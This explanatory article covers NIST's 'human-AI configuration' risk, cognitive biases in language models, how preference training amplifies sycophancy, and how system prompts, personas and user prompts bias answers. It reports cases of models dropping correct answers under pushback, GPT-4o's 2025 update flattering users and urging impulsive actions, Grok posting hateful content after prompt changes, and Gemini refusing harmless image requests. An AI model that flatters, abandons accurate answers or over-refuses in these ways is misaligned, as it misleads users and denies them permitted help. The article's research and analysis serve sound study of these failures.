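# Human-AI Configuration: How Human Error and Automation Bias Enter Generative AI Systems

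## What human-AI configuration means

Human-AI configuration is how people and an AI system divide work and interact. The term comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and measurement methods. NIST lists it as one of twelve risks in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a volume on generative AI known as the Generative AI Profile. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content. Its best-known form is the large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT.

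In one of NIST's examples, a model writes a false summary of a patient's records, and a doctor who believes it chooses the wrong treatment. For instance, the summary might say that the patient has no known allergies when the record lists penicillin, and the doctor might prescribe penicillin without opening the record. Either a correct summary or a quick check of the record would have prevented the harm. How often both mistakes happen together depends on how many patients the hospital has the doctor see in an hour, whether it links the summary to the record, and whether it tells her how often the summaries are wrong.

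### NIST's two statements of the idea

NIST had already described the idea in Appendix C of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI of any kind. According to the appendix, "Human-AI configurations can span from fully autonomous to fully manual." A system can make the decision itself, pass it to a human expert, or give an additional opinion to a person who decides. The appendix gives a model that improves video compression as an example of a system that needs no human oversight.

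The appendix also attributes errors to the cognitive biases of the people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and use AI, both as individuals and as groups. An organization's habits influence how it builds its teams and who controls the decisions. These biases are not always harmful, but they can get worse when a system is opaque, presumably because a person who cannot see how a result came about has little to check her assumptions against.

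NIST listed all this among the issues that need more research and acknowledged that the evidence was unsettled. In perceptual tasks, a person and an AI system together can make more biased decisions than either would alone, but the same pairing can improve performance when it is better organized. NIST also wanted more study of how far people have the power and the incentive to challenge AI output, and suggested collecting data on how often and why they overrule systems in actual use.

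The 2024 Profile is narrower. There NIST defines human-AI configuration as "arrangements of or interactions between a human and an AI system" that can lead to any of five bad outcomes for the human:

- inappropriately anthropomorphizing the system, that is, attributing human traits such as understanding or feeling to it;
- algorithmic aversion, or rejecting advice because it comes from a machine;
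- automation bias, which NIST glosses as "excessive deference to automated systems";
- over-reliance, or accepting output when it is wrong;
- emotional entanglement, an attachment to the system that may harm the person psychologically.

Section 2.7 of the Profile discusses the subject more fully, in three short paragraphs, but leaves out anthropomorphizing. To explain the other outcomes, it starts with experts in medicine or law, who may know little about how AI systems work and so avoid tools that would help them. Or they may come to rely on the tools too much over time, because the technology is complex and increasingly reliable. This explanation makes reliability one of the causes of over-reliance, so it gives little reason to hope that better models will remove the problem.

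The 2023 appendix is mostly about what people put into a system, while the 2024 definition is mostly about what happens to the person who uses it. Explaining the penicillin case requires both, because the doctor's misplaced trust is only the last in a series of human contributions.

### How a generative system is made and used

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, much of it from web pages, books and code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 when that probability is 0.5 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. It measures how well the predictions match the text, not whether the text is true, so learning a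 common misconception lowers the penalty just as learning a fact does.

This causes confabulation, which is false content that a model states with confidence. NIST calls it "a natural result" of the design, and also uses the term for output that departs from the material in the prompt or contradicts what the model wrote earlier in the same context. The more common term is hallucination, which some commenters told NIST attributes human characteristics to software, though confabulation is also a medical term for patients who fill gaps in memory with things that never happened. For example, a model can write "No known allergies", a very common line in medical records, for a patient whose record contains something else. NIST considers the problem especially relevant to open-ended requests for long answers and to fields that require expertise or a lot of context. A model may also invent reasoning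 or citations, which give the reader more reason to trust a wrong answer.

Besides training models to predict the next word, developers now train them heavily on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, where they can reward correct results directly. There is no comparable answer key for a summary of a patient's notes.

After the first stage of training, the developer tunes the model on human ratings. Raters compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and their choices form the preference data. In one common method, a second model learns to predict these choices, and the developer adjusts the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. This tuning makes the model helpful and polite, but it makes the model accurate only as far as raters can recognize accuracy and care about it.

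The deployer, in this case the hospital or its software supplier, adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything. The user then writes her own prompt, often with documents attached. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens and produces its output one token at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A person reads the output and decides what to do.

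An agent is a model that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or sending email, rather than only answering. People often decide in advance what an agent may do, or review its actions afterward, so a mistake can take effect before anyone sees it.

People can introduce an error at each of these steps. The hospital case supplies an imagined example for every one.

| Step | Who can introduce an error | Example |
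|---|---|---|
| Learning from text | Writers of the text; developers who select it | Medical web pages repeat outdated advice on doses |
| Tuning on ratings | Raters; developers who write their instructions | Raters without medical training prefer a fluent summary to an accurate one |
| System prompt | Developer or deployer | A 100-word limit squeezes out the allergy |
| User prompt | User | The doctor asks for confirmation that penicillin is safe, where an open question would have been better |
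| Output | Designers who decide how it appears (besides the model's own errors) | The screen shows the summary with no link to the record |
| Human decision | User or reviewer | The doctor signs without opening the record |
| Agent action | Whoever sets the agent's permissions or approves its actions | The agent sends the prescription to the pharmacy before anyone checks it |

A leading question from one doctor affects one patient, while a flaw in the training text or the ratings can affect everyone who uses the model or the products other companies build on it. NIST describes such widely shared models as "bottlenecks", or single points of failure. Flaws in the training text or ratings are also harder for the doctor to notice, because she can reread her own question but can't inspect the raters' preferences.

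### Three kinds of bias

Some of these errors are random, while others consistently lean in one direction. In its 2023 framework, NIST sorts the second group into three kinds of bias and stresses that each can occur without prejudice, partiality or discriminatory intent.

Systemic bias exists in datasets, in the norms and practices of organizations, and in the society that uses AI. The 2024 Profile gives a likely example, in which text-to-image models show too few women when users ask for pictures of CEOs, doctors, lawyers or judges. A model would learn that pattern from pictures and captions from a world in which men have held most of those jobs, even if the people who collected the data made no mistakes.

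Statistical and computational bias often comes from samples that do not represent the people or situations the system will deal with. A language model may do worse in languages other than English, or in some dialects, partly because it learned from much less text in them.

Human-cognitive bias concerns how people perceive a system's information when they make a decision or fill in what is missing, and how they think about the system's purpose. A hospital manager shows this bias by seeing good summaries in English and assuming that the Vietnamese ones are as good. Through that assumption, the system's statistical weakness in Vietnamese reaches patients. NIST warns that this kind of misplaced trust could leave the affected group worse off than if nobody had used the AI system.

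The categories overlap, so the lack of women in the pictures could count as systemic or statistical bias. The label matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A better sample corrects a statistical bias but not a systemic one, because even a perfectly representative sample of an unequal profession reproduces the inequality.

### Weaknesses of the definition

The 2024 definition combines a cause, the arrangement, with its effects, the five outcomes. It covers any arrangement that can result in one of these outcomes, and almost any arrangement can. For example, one doctor may over-rely on a well-designed tool, and another may refuse to use it. The definition therefore does not help an organization tell a good configuration from a bad one. NIST partly explains why the definition mixes cause and effect by saying that it labels some risks on its list by their outcome and others by their object or source.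 Confabulation is an outcome, while human-AI configuration is a source defined together with its outcomes.

Some of the five outcomes also overlap. The definition lists over-reliance and automation bias separately, but Section 2.7 gives over-reliance as an example of automation bias. Algorithmic aversion is the opposite of both. A prominent warning on every summary might lead one doctor to check the record and another to ignore correct summaries, so a single rating of "configuration risk" would hide whether people rely on the system too much or too little. It is more useful to apply the word "configuration" only to the arrangement and to measure each outcome separately.

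None of the five outcomes covers a rater's preference for fluent answers or a badly written system prompt. A reader has to look for these in the 2023 appendix or in the Profile's separate entry on harmful bias.

In a footnote to the Profile, NIST suggests one way to group its twelve risks: technical failure, misuse by humans "(or malicious use)", and harm to society at large. It places human-AI configuration under misuse, along with chemical and biological weapons information and abusive imagery. The penicillin case fits that group badly, because the doctor wanted to treat her patient and used the tool for its intended purpose.

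NIST calls the grouping "one possible way" to sort the risks, bases it partly on a British-led international report on AI safety, and acknowledges that some risks cut across the groups. Misuse need not imply malice, since elsewhere in the Profile NIST writes of misuse by people "adversarial or not". But that same passage treats risks from interaction between a person and an AI system as distinct from misuse, which contradicts the footnote and is the better reading. NIST could also have listed human-AI configuration in more than one group, since data privacy appears in all three. An organization that takes the footnote at face value may give the problem to the staff who look for attackers, and monitoring for abuse will not find a conscientious doctor who trusts a summary too much.

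### Revisions since 2024

NIST published the Profile on July 26, 2024, under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the Profile remains in place. In June 2026, the July 2024 text was still the only version on the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The only newer profile in progress covered critical infrastructure and was still a concept note in April 2026.

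NIST is revising the 2023 framework. One reason, according to a notice above the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), is that the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Human-AI configuration is not on that list, but Appendix C, which introduces the idea, recommends demographically diverse teams, so the revision may well affect that appendix. As of August 2026, NIST had not published the new text, and the 2023 and 2024 wording still stood.

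## How human biases enter through training data and ratings

A language model can pick up a human bias by copying it from training text or by being rewarded for answers that biased raters liked. If doctors' notes tend to repeat whichever diagnosis someone suggested first, a model that learns to predict those notes will tend to repeat it too, even without any ratings. If raters mark down any summary that contradicts the doctor's own impression, the model learns to agree with doctors, even if every note in its training text was sound. A developer who wants to remove the bias needs to know which of these happened, because cleaning the text won't correct a bias that came from the ratings.

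### Human-looking biases in models

Researchers usually look for copied biases by giving models the kind of test psychologists give people. Anchoring occurs when a first number or suggestion pulls a later judgement towards it. A framing effect occurs when rewording a choice changes the answer even though the facts are the same, as when someone prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing.

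Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave 20 models 30,000 such tests covering 30 biases. Each test pairs a neutral question with a version that contains a trigger for the bias. In an anchoring example from Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), who reused the tests in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, the neutral version asks what percentage to allocate to some purpose, and the other version first asks whether it will be more than 74%. The score is the difference between the model's average answers to the two versions, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A positive score means the trigger moved the model's answers in the same direction as it moves people's.

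The results depend a good deal on the model and the test. In *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), models gave answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases, across eight biases that included anchoring and framing. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, examined the probabilities that six open models assigned to possible answers and found that anchors mostly shifted them in the same direction as in humans, though by very different amounts. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, describes a study in the journal NEJM AI in which models' clinical recommendations often showed larger biases than those of practising doctors.

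The main evidence for omission bias comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). Models faced with moral dilemmas usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more than human participants. A second study with 490 people found the same bias. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", which the people did not, so rewording the question could reverse a model's advice even when the physical action stayed the same. Some caution is due because Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings do not hold up.

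None of these tests shows copying directly. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, came closer by telling GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 how people behave and then asking the models to choose. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, they told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would prefer the larger amount, so this doesn't show that people like Tenits better, but the models still favoured Tenits. In another experiment, the researchers gave the models abstracts of papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The stronger the loss aversion in the abstract, the more loss-averse the model's choices were, even though the abstracts described it as a bias.

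The second result is weaker than it looks, because the prompt instructed the models to use only the information provided, which makes copying likely. Both experiments also put the human behaviour in the prompt. Models may plausibly treat behaviour in their training text the same way, but neither experiment tested this.

### Whether the cause is human-like too

A model can make the same error as a person for a different reason. One classic account of anchoring is that people start from the number they heard and adjust too little. This account fits the evidence on models poorly. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) measured anchoring in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on an index where 0 means the anchor had no effect and 1 means the model roughly repeated it. People score about 0.49. The model scored exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions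 about invented quantities. It had no middle range like that of people with partial knowledge, whose answers move part of the way toward the anchor.

Repeating the anchor may be sensible when the quantity is invented, because the model has no other information. Telling bias from reasonable use of a hint would require questions on which the model has partial knowledge, and the experiment did not include any. Confidence seems to affect anchoring more than accuracy does. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong but followed them when their confidence was low, even if they were right.

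Other biases don't resemble the human ones. Of the biases that *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested in seven models, only anchoring ran in the human direction on average. The rest ran the opposite way in every model, with one exception. The habit of answering "no" to moral dilemmas is also hard to explain as copying if people don't share it. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the classic errors, though the classic questions are all over the internet, so better scores may partly reflect familiar wording. The paper also cites earlier work in which many wrong answers came from slips that no human bias would produce, such as sound reasoning followed by a wrong result.

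*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the case for taking the resemblance seriously: if models reproduce human biases, they may be using shortcuts that at least function like ours. That could be true of some biases and not others. This matters in practice because remedies that work on people may fail on models. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, no amount of extra reasoning weakened an anchor, though slower, more careful thought might be expected to. An instruction to restate every number before answering helped slightly on all five anchoring questions, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

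### What pretraining and tuning each contribute

After pretraining a model on a large body of text and before training it on ratings, developers usually add instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers to requests. Itzhak and colleagues tested whether biases come from pretraining or instruction tuning by tuning two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of sample answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated every combination with three random seeds because chance alone shifts the scores somewhat. They then computed 32 bias scores for each model and checked whether the scores were more alike among models with the same pretraining or the same tuning data.

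Pretraining mattered more than tuning data. On a scale from −1 to 1 measuring how cohesive the groups were, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by tuning data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had tuned.

Still, 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlap heavily. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from their training text. Tuning also had an effect. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Both models scored close to zero before tuning. Afterwards, the original tuned version of T5 scored 0.50 and that of OLMo −0.32, and most of the swapped models kept the direction of their pretrained parent. Tuning seems to bring out a bias whose direction was set in pretraining.

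### How preference training works

Training on ratings adds a source of bias separate from copying. In the common method, raters choose between answers. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score. The developer then adjusts the language model toward high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version.

A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the comparisons themselves. To train the reward model, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the scores r of two answers into a probability:

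P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%.

Suppose a user says that antibiotics will cure her cold. A correct answer that contradicts her has a quality of 2.0, and a wrong answer that agrees with her has a quality of 1.5. Raters who care only about quality choose the wrong answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.5)), or about 38% of the time. If they unknowingly add 0.8 to any answer that agrees with the user, the wrong answer rises to 2.3, and they choose it about 57% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices can't separate quality from the bonus, so it learns to score the wrong answer 0.3 higher than the correct one.

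Adjusting the language model toward high scores can turn this slight preference into a strong habit, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this method.) In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(βr), where β is how hard the developer pushes for reward. If the model starts out agreeing with the user 30% of the time, and these two answers are the only ones possible, the formula gives:

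| Pressure (β) | Model agrees, unbiased raters | Model agrees, raters add 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 21% | 37% |
| 5 | 3% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 90% |

Raters whose choices were close to chance have produced a model that nearly always agrees. The result also depends on how often the model agreed at the start. A model that began by agreeing 0.1% of the time would reach only about 2% at the highest pressure in the table, because there was so little agreement to amplify.

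Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement when a user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with the models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several replies, they got more agreement on those questions and less on the others, as the theory predicts.

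### What raters reward

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) linked it to ratings in an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found it in all five assistants they tested. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user objected. They then had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data by 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though raters also favored truthfulness, and no single feature changed the probability that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points.

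In a second experiment relevant to length and confident tone, Sharma and colleagues had a version of Claude 1.3 write answers that endorsed 266 misconceptions. To make the answers persuasive, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest. They then used the reward model behind Claude 2 to compare these answers with truthful ones. The persuasive falsehood outscored a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually lost to a correction that also explained the user's mistake, but still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Explanation adds both length and an air of authority, so it is unclear which of these the reward model favoured. Human raters, who had no internet access, usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. On harder misconceptions, a rater may have little besides the writing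 to judge by.

Later work makes the preference for agreement look smaller and less uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with claims that needed correcting. It measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and many of the larger margins came from cases where agreeing was right.

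The collections differed most when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. One possible reason is that Arena voters judge replies to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more because they share the misconception in the prompt. The Meta figures fit that idea, but the collections also differ in their instructions, raters and mix of questions.

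Developers increasingly have another model do the rating according to written criteria, and bias can enter through those criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for pleasant-sounding values. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. They trained a small Llama model on rules for 20 such values and, separately, on rules for their opposites. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when trained on the values and 36.9% when trained on the opposites. The difference is modest, given that the researchers picked the 20 values because they were likely to cause inappropriate agreement. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

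### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled it out on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The company's explanation centres on ratings. Among several changes, the update added a reward signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but it believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused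 too much on short-term feedback". These are a company's early conclusions about its own product, and it published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal from the update.

OpenAI's review before release repeated the problem. The automated tests looked good, and a small trial with users went well, presumably in part because those users liked being agreed with. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went with the users' verdict. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add such tests and treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a release.

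### Where sycophancy begins

Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic even before preference training, although their work and the GPT-4o episode made that training a natural explanation for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. They used separate tests to check whether a model drops a correct answer when the user argues, echoes the user's opinions, or flatters people who ask for personal advice. The scores below are averages over the three models, and higher numbers mean more sycophancy.

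| Test | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Echoes opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine model-test pairs, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Instruction tuning caused the large increase. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data contributes more to sycophancy than raters' preferences do. The two causes are hard to separate completely because developers often take their sample answers from existing models. If those models had learned to please raters, a new model trained on their answers would learn to do the same.

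The models in this study have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and their developers published the full training recipe. A company that gives heavy weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may get a different result, so the study does not contradict OpenAI's account of GPT-4o.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain part of the disagreement between studies by separating how strongly a model favors its own answer from how far a user's claim shifts that preference. They measure the preference as the natural logarithm of the probability of the model's answer divided by the probability of the answer the user suggests. This is about 2.1 when the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, and about 0.5 when they are 0.5 and 0.3. A claim that lowers the value by 1.0 changes the model's answer in the second case but not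 the first, although its influence is the same in both. Tuning strengthens a model's preference for its own answer, so a tuned model can change its answer less often without being any less influenced by users' claims.

Yao and colleagues applied this measure to 13 versions of open models and found two behaviours with different origins. After pretraining alone, every model already followed claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim influenced it more than an unreliable person's. The tendency to drop an answer because the user objects mostly appeared after tuning. When the user wrote only that the answer seemed wrong, pretrained models largely kept it, while every tuned model dropped correct answers more often than the pretrained model it was built from. If the user also named an alternative, most tuned models gave up firm answers about as readily as shaky ones, which looks more like compliance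 than a response to evidence.

That seems to conflict with the top row of the table, where pretrained models drop correct answers most often. But the tests differ. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations, which give a model more to follow than a bare objection does.

Work on models' internals also points to an early origin. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) traced the effect of hints about the answer in multiple-choice questions to particular attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. These heads were already there after pretraining. A little tuning as an assistant switched them on in conversation, and a final round of reinforcement learning strengthened the hints' effect. The models studied had up to 14 billion parameters.

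### Changes to training that reduce sycophancy

Training an assistant doesn't have to make it sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put the same questions to 14 commercial and open models from 2024 to 2026, with no information about the user, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, and some Claude models were close to zero. Newer models are sometimes more sycophantic than older ones. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models in which a higher score means more sycophancy, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.15 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 3.29, while the older 2.0 Flash scored 2.77. These comparisons show that companies' choices affect sycophancy, but not which choices are responsible.

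In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked for guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate rose from 9% to 18% when users pushed back. For training, the company wrote artificial relationship scenarios based on the ways people push back, had the model produce two answers to each, and had another copy of Claude grade the answers against the company's written principles. It then tested new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationships was half that of Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much the new training contributed, because much else changed between the two models.

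Developers can also correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops preference training from increasing sycophancy. In the antibiotics example, a penalty of 0.3 just cancels the wrong answer's lead, so the model would still agree 30% of the time, as it did at the start. Removing the raters' whole bonus of 0.8 would bring the rate below 30%. The remedy is theoretical so far, though they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. It needs a reliable detector of agreement, and preventing an increase helps little if most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, as it was in Yang's models. Yang and colleagues would intervene earlier, when developers select text and sample answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest more representative raters and a better balance of cases in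 the preference data. Neither group trained a model to test its proposal.

Consistency training has more experimental support. The developer records the model's answer to a plain question, adds a hint such as the user's own guess, and trains the model to give the recorded answer anyway. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites several studies in which this reduced sycophancy, and one, by Africa and Mani, in which it made existing faults worse. The method carries that risk because the recorded answer may itself be wrong. Another limit, given in the title of *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), is that a model can learn to ignore hints without learning which ones to trust. A doctor's hunch about the diagnosis should not change what a summary says about the test results, but if she adds that the patient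 is allergic to penicillin, the summary should include it.

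## How settings and prompts introduce bias

A trained model's answers also depend on text that deployers and users write. A mistake in the deployer's text is present in every conversation, usually where users can't see it, and users add mistakes of their own.

### System prompts

A single conversation may include instructions from several sources. The model's developer writes the ones with the highest priority, the company that builds the product adds its own, and the user's have the lowest priority. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that companies often can't see one another's additions and that users see none of them. Some products also add information about the user, such as their profession or facts saved from earlier chats.

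Neumann and colleagues tested whether it matters where a model is told the user's demographic group. They tested six commercial models with 50 groups, putting the information (for example, that the user was a Christian) in the system prompt, in the user's message or nowhere. The models then described other groups and made rankings in 40 scenarios about allocating resources. All six gave more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater in larger models. The system prompt could also shift the rankings further from the order the models gave without the information. A deployer who tries out a sentence in the chat window may therefore underestimate its effect in the system prompt.

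### The Grok and Gemini failures

Grok, a chatbot made by the company xAI, replies to users on the social network X. In 2025, xAI twice traced offensive or false posts by Grok to changes in its instructions. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users hadn't asked about it. According to a company statement quoted by IT-Online, a South African news site, someone had altered Grok's prompt on May 14 without authorization, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the change bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, tighten the review of changes and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

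The second failure came less than two months later. On July 7, a software update restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. xAI looked for the cause by removing parts of the instructions and comparing the results, a method called ablation. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the company blamed three lines. They told Grok to be blunt and not worry about offending the politically correct, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

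None of these lines mentions Hitler or Jews. According to xAI, the instruction about tone was especially harmful because it made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, instead of answering responsibly or refusing. In effect, the instruction, which applied to all users, gave them more influence over Grok's answers.

xAI was explaining its own failure, and it gave no figures for how much each line contributed. Its account may also be incomplete. PolitiFact reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Those lines are not among the three that xAI blamed. The New York Times later asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. In one result, according to the AI news site The Decoder,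 Grok declined under the May 16 prompt to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but took a position under the July prompt.

Google's image generation failure in February 2024 came from a default meant to reduce bias. Google had tuned the Gemini app's image generator to show a range of people. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explains that this tuning didn't account for requests that clearly shouldn't show a range, such as those for people in a particular historical setting. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google stopped the app from generating images of people while it worked on a fix. Showing a range of people is sensible when the user asks for someone walking a dog, but the default also affected requests that already specified who should appear.

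### Personas

A deployer can also give the model a persona, which is a role such as "You are a cardiologist" or a description of how to behave. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how much a persona can change a medical decision. They simulated a spine surgery department with seven AI agents and gave it 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. They kept the case reports and risk assessments identical in every run and changed only the instructions to the head of department, who made the decision, and to the deputy.

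With no persona, the head chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs. An autocratic head did so in 93% and an avoidant one in 2%. Nearly all the decisions still included eventual surgery, so the persona mainly determined whether the patient had more tests first. Part of the effect came from direct instructions, because the researchers had told the autocratic head to decide quickly and the avoidant one to prefer not operating. But personality descriptions alone, with no mention of treatment or tests, produced 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant one.

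The experiment also casts doubt on treating agreement between repeated runs as a sign of reliability, as some clinical systems do. All three runs agreed in 50% of cases without a persona, and in 85–90% with the autocratic or avoidant persona. But a head that nearly always gives the same answer will be consistent whatever is wrong with the patient, and agreement in 81–86% of cases would be expected by chance alone.

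People more often use expert personas, hoping for better answers. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks from real conversations, with and without the persona the user had assigned. According to an AI grader, the personas increased expert depth in seven of the models, by up to 20 percentage points. But all eight models followed checkable instructions, such as word limits and required formats, less often, by 17 to 30 points. A hospital that tells its model to be an experienced cardiologist may get richer summaries that more often break the hospital's rules. Ji and colleagues also report more unsupported details, such as invented references, but the change was under 2.5 points in every model, and two models produced fewer.

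Expert personas don't reliably make answers more accurate. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested 12 personas and found that they helped with some kinds of writing but lowered scores in every subject area of a multiple-choice knowledge test. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found only small overall differences across 1,140 questions, with the best results in advisory fields such as medicine and psychology. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but that adding irrelevant details to a persona could lower performance by almost 30 points.

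### Four faults in users' prompts

Users can bias an answer with a much shorter text. Besides giving the model an anchor, they can ask a leading question, which signals the answer they want. A false premise is an untrue claim that the prompt takes for granted, and a missing fact is something the model needs but the user doesn't mention. A doctor might make each mistake like this:

| Fault | Neutral prompt | Faulty prompt |
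|---|---|---|
| Leading question | Is this rash an allergic reaction? | This rash is an allergic reaction, right? |
| Anchor | How many falls do these notes record? | I think there were about ten falls. How many do these notes record? |
| False premise | Has this patient ever taken warfarin? | When did this patient stop taking warfarin? (She never took it.) |
| Missing fact | Suggest an antibiotic for this patient, who is allergic to penicillin. | Suggest an antibiotic for this patient. |

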